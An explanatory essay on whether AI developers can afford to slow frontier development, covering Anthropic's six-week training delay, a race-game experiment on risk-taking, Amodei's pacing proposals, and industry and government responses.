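Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He argued that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch's index supports this. At 15 points a year, six weeks of progress comes to about 1.7 points, twice the margin by which Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June. A delay of the same length also gives up more progress as development speeds up. METR, which spent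 part of the autumn inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, but if the doubling is right, waiting six weeks now gives up as much progress as waiting twelve weeks did then.

A company can recover some of the time it loses to a delay. Smaller research projects continue at Anthropic during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time. A company that waits also keeps receiving chips, so it can do the postponed work faster. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the share of computing power it spends on capability research lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22, because most of the work happens later, with more chips.

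Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its prospectus five weeks earlier, as a risk to investors. It warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expected a large loss.

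Investors didn't seem to expect the delay to hurt Anthropic. On the day of the announcement, its shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because careful investors already knew about the delay from the prospectus. Tech Trenches also points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. The price was still below the $111.50 at which trading had opened eleven days before.

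A more basic problem, according to Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. The post accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it notes that Anthropic still released the products that earn money now: Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it will lose them in 2027, when the postponed model would have been on sale.

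Anthropic's rivals may have moved ahead by the time it stops waiting. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan post opposing any slowdown, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. If Google keeps up that pace while Anthropic waits, 2027 will be a better test of how much a delay hurts a company than anything in 2026.

### What people do when a rival takes risks

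Companies rarely slow down while their rivals speed up, so researchers have studied the choice in a simpler setting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the decisions of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

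Each unsafe choice raised the winner's risk of losing everything. A player who chose unsafe development in every round faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. The loser kept its earnings from earlier rounds, which were small compared with the prize.

These rules make racing tempting. In a nine-round race, the average length, in the 90 percent group, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins by half a step and takes the whole prize, with a 10 percent risk of losing it, and so can expect about 99 points. If both are unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when the first-mover advantage is enormous and the smallest lead secures it, but it can't show whether AI is like that.

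Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a person's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. Participants often chose unsafe development even in the 90 percent group. The researchers later added the 10 percent group and then looked for other patterns.

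The clearest result was that people copied their opponents. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant's next choice would be unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent's last choice had been unsafe. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. If both players had just been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis ignored participants' opening choices. Among participants who had just taken a risk against a safe opponent, the estimate instead linked being ahead to slightly more risk-taking.

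The paper acknowledges other limits. Reckless players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could also ruin rivals and bystanders. Every player had a competitor, so the results can't show how much more carefully they would have played without one.

If companies copy one another as the participants did, one company's visible caution could make its rival more careful. But participants saw their opponent's last choice before every round, and AI companies see much less of what their rivals do. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't say so publicly until 23 October. A competitor that had slowed down to match the pause could have stayed slow for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

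### Slowing down alone and together

Amodei's proposals begin with this problem of visibility. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that worry him. Models now show those problems, and he believes an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six weeks are 6 to 12 percent of that extra time.

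Anthropic promised to take only one step alone, which was to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who have much the same access as employees and check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Limiting the speed of progress would require agreement with the other companies, and probably help from governments, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal difficulties. Amodei also wanted talks with China and continued restrictions on its access to advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that companies should work on voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time to pass.

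Giving evaluators access takes away some of a company's privacy but hardly slows it down, so a company could keep this promise even if it thought a lead was extremely valuable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Even this promise has proved hard to keep in full. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have done good things but haven't given evaluators everything an employee would see, because they have trade secrets to protect.

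Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. This shows that a company can wait without an agreement. But Meta was about six months behind the leaders on Epoch's index that September, so it had no lead to lose. It is harder to expect a company that leads by a few weeks to delay a model.

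Governments were less interested in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". Both governments seem to have treated a call for restraint as a competitive move.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to several layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties for breaking the agreement and no limit on the speed of development. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much such an agreement could reduce risk. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5, and all of them still raced, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With a common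 limit on capability research as well, it would fall to 4 percent. These figures, like Gan's others, are illustrative, but the difference between 54 and 4 percent comes from the incentive to arrive early, which audits don't remove.

In Gan's model, restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. Amodei still went further alone in November than he had in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and that nobody has said who will check.

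The rule is aimed at leads that might compound. Suppose Alder trains a new frontier model every four months and uses each one to help build the next. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12 percent, and by less if researchers can keep working with the older model. If Alder alone waits, it could fall up to six weeks behind over a year and three models, enough to lose first place in a close race. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait could lengthen the cycle by three quarters, but if every developer had to observe it, none would fall behind another because of it.

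In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also gives a reason other than profit for staying ahead. He thinks a company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because employees and customers value them, and that this works better if the company is in the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi replies that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes, and that Anthropic's standards aren't high enough to justify the extra speed. If Amodei is right, even a developer that cares mainly about safety has a reason not to give up its lead.

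OpenAI published its own appeal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but gave no threshold or date and did not say who would enforce them.

A law could protect the companies already ahead. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford mandatory testing, evaluators and waiting periods, while a smaller developer trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so a newcomer could get most of the way there without facing them, but would become subject to them just as it began to threaten the leaders.
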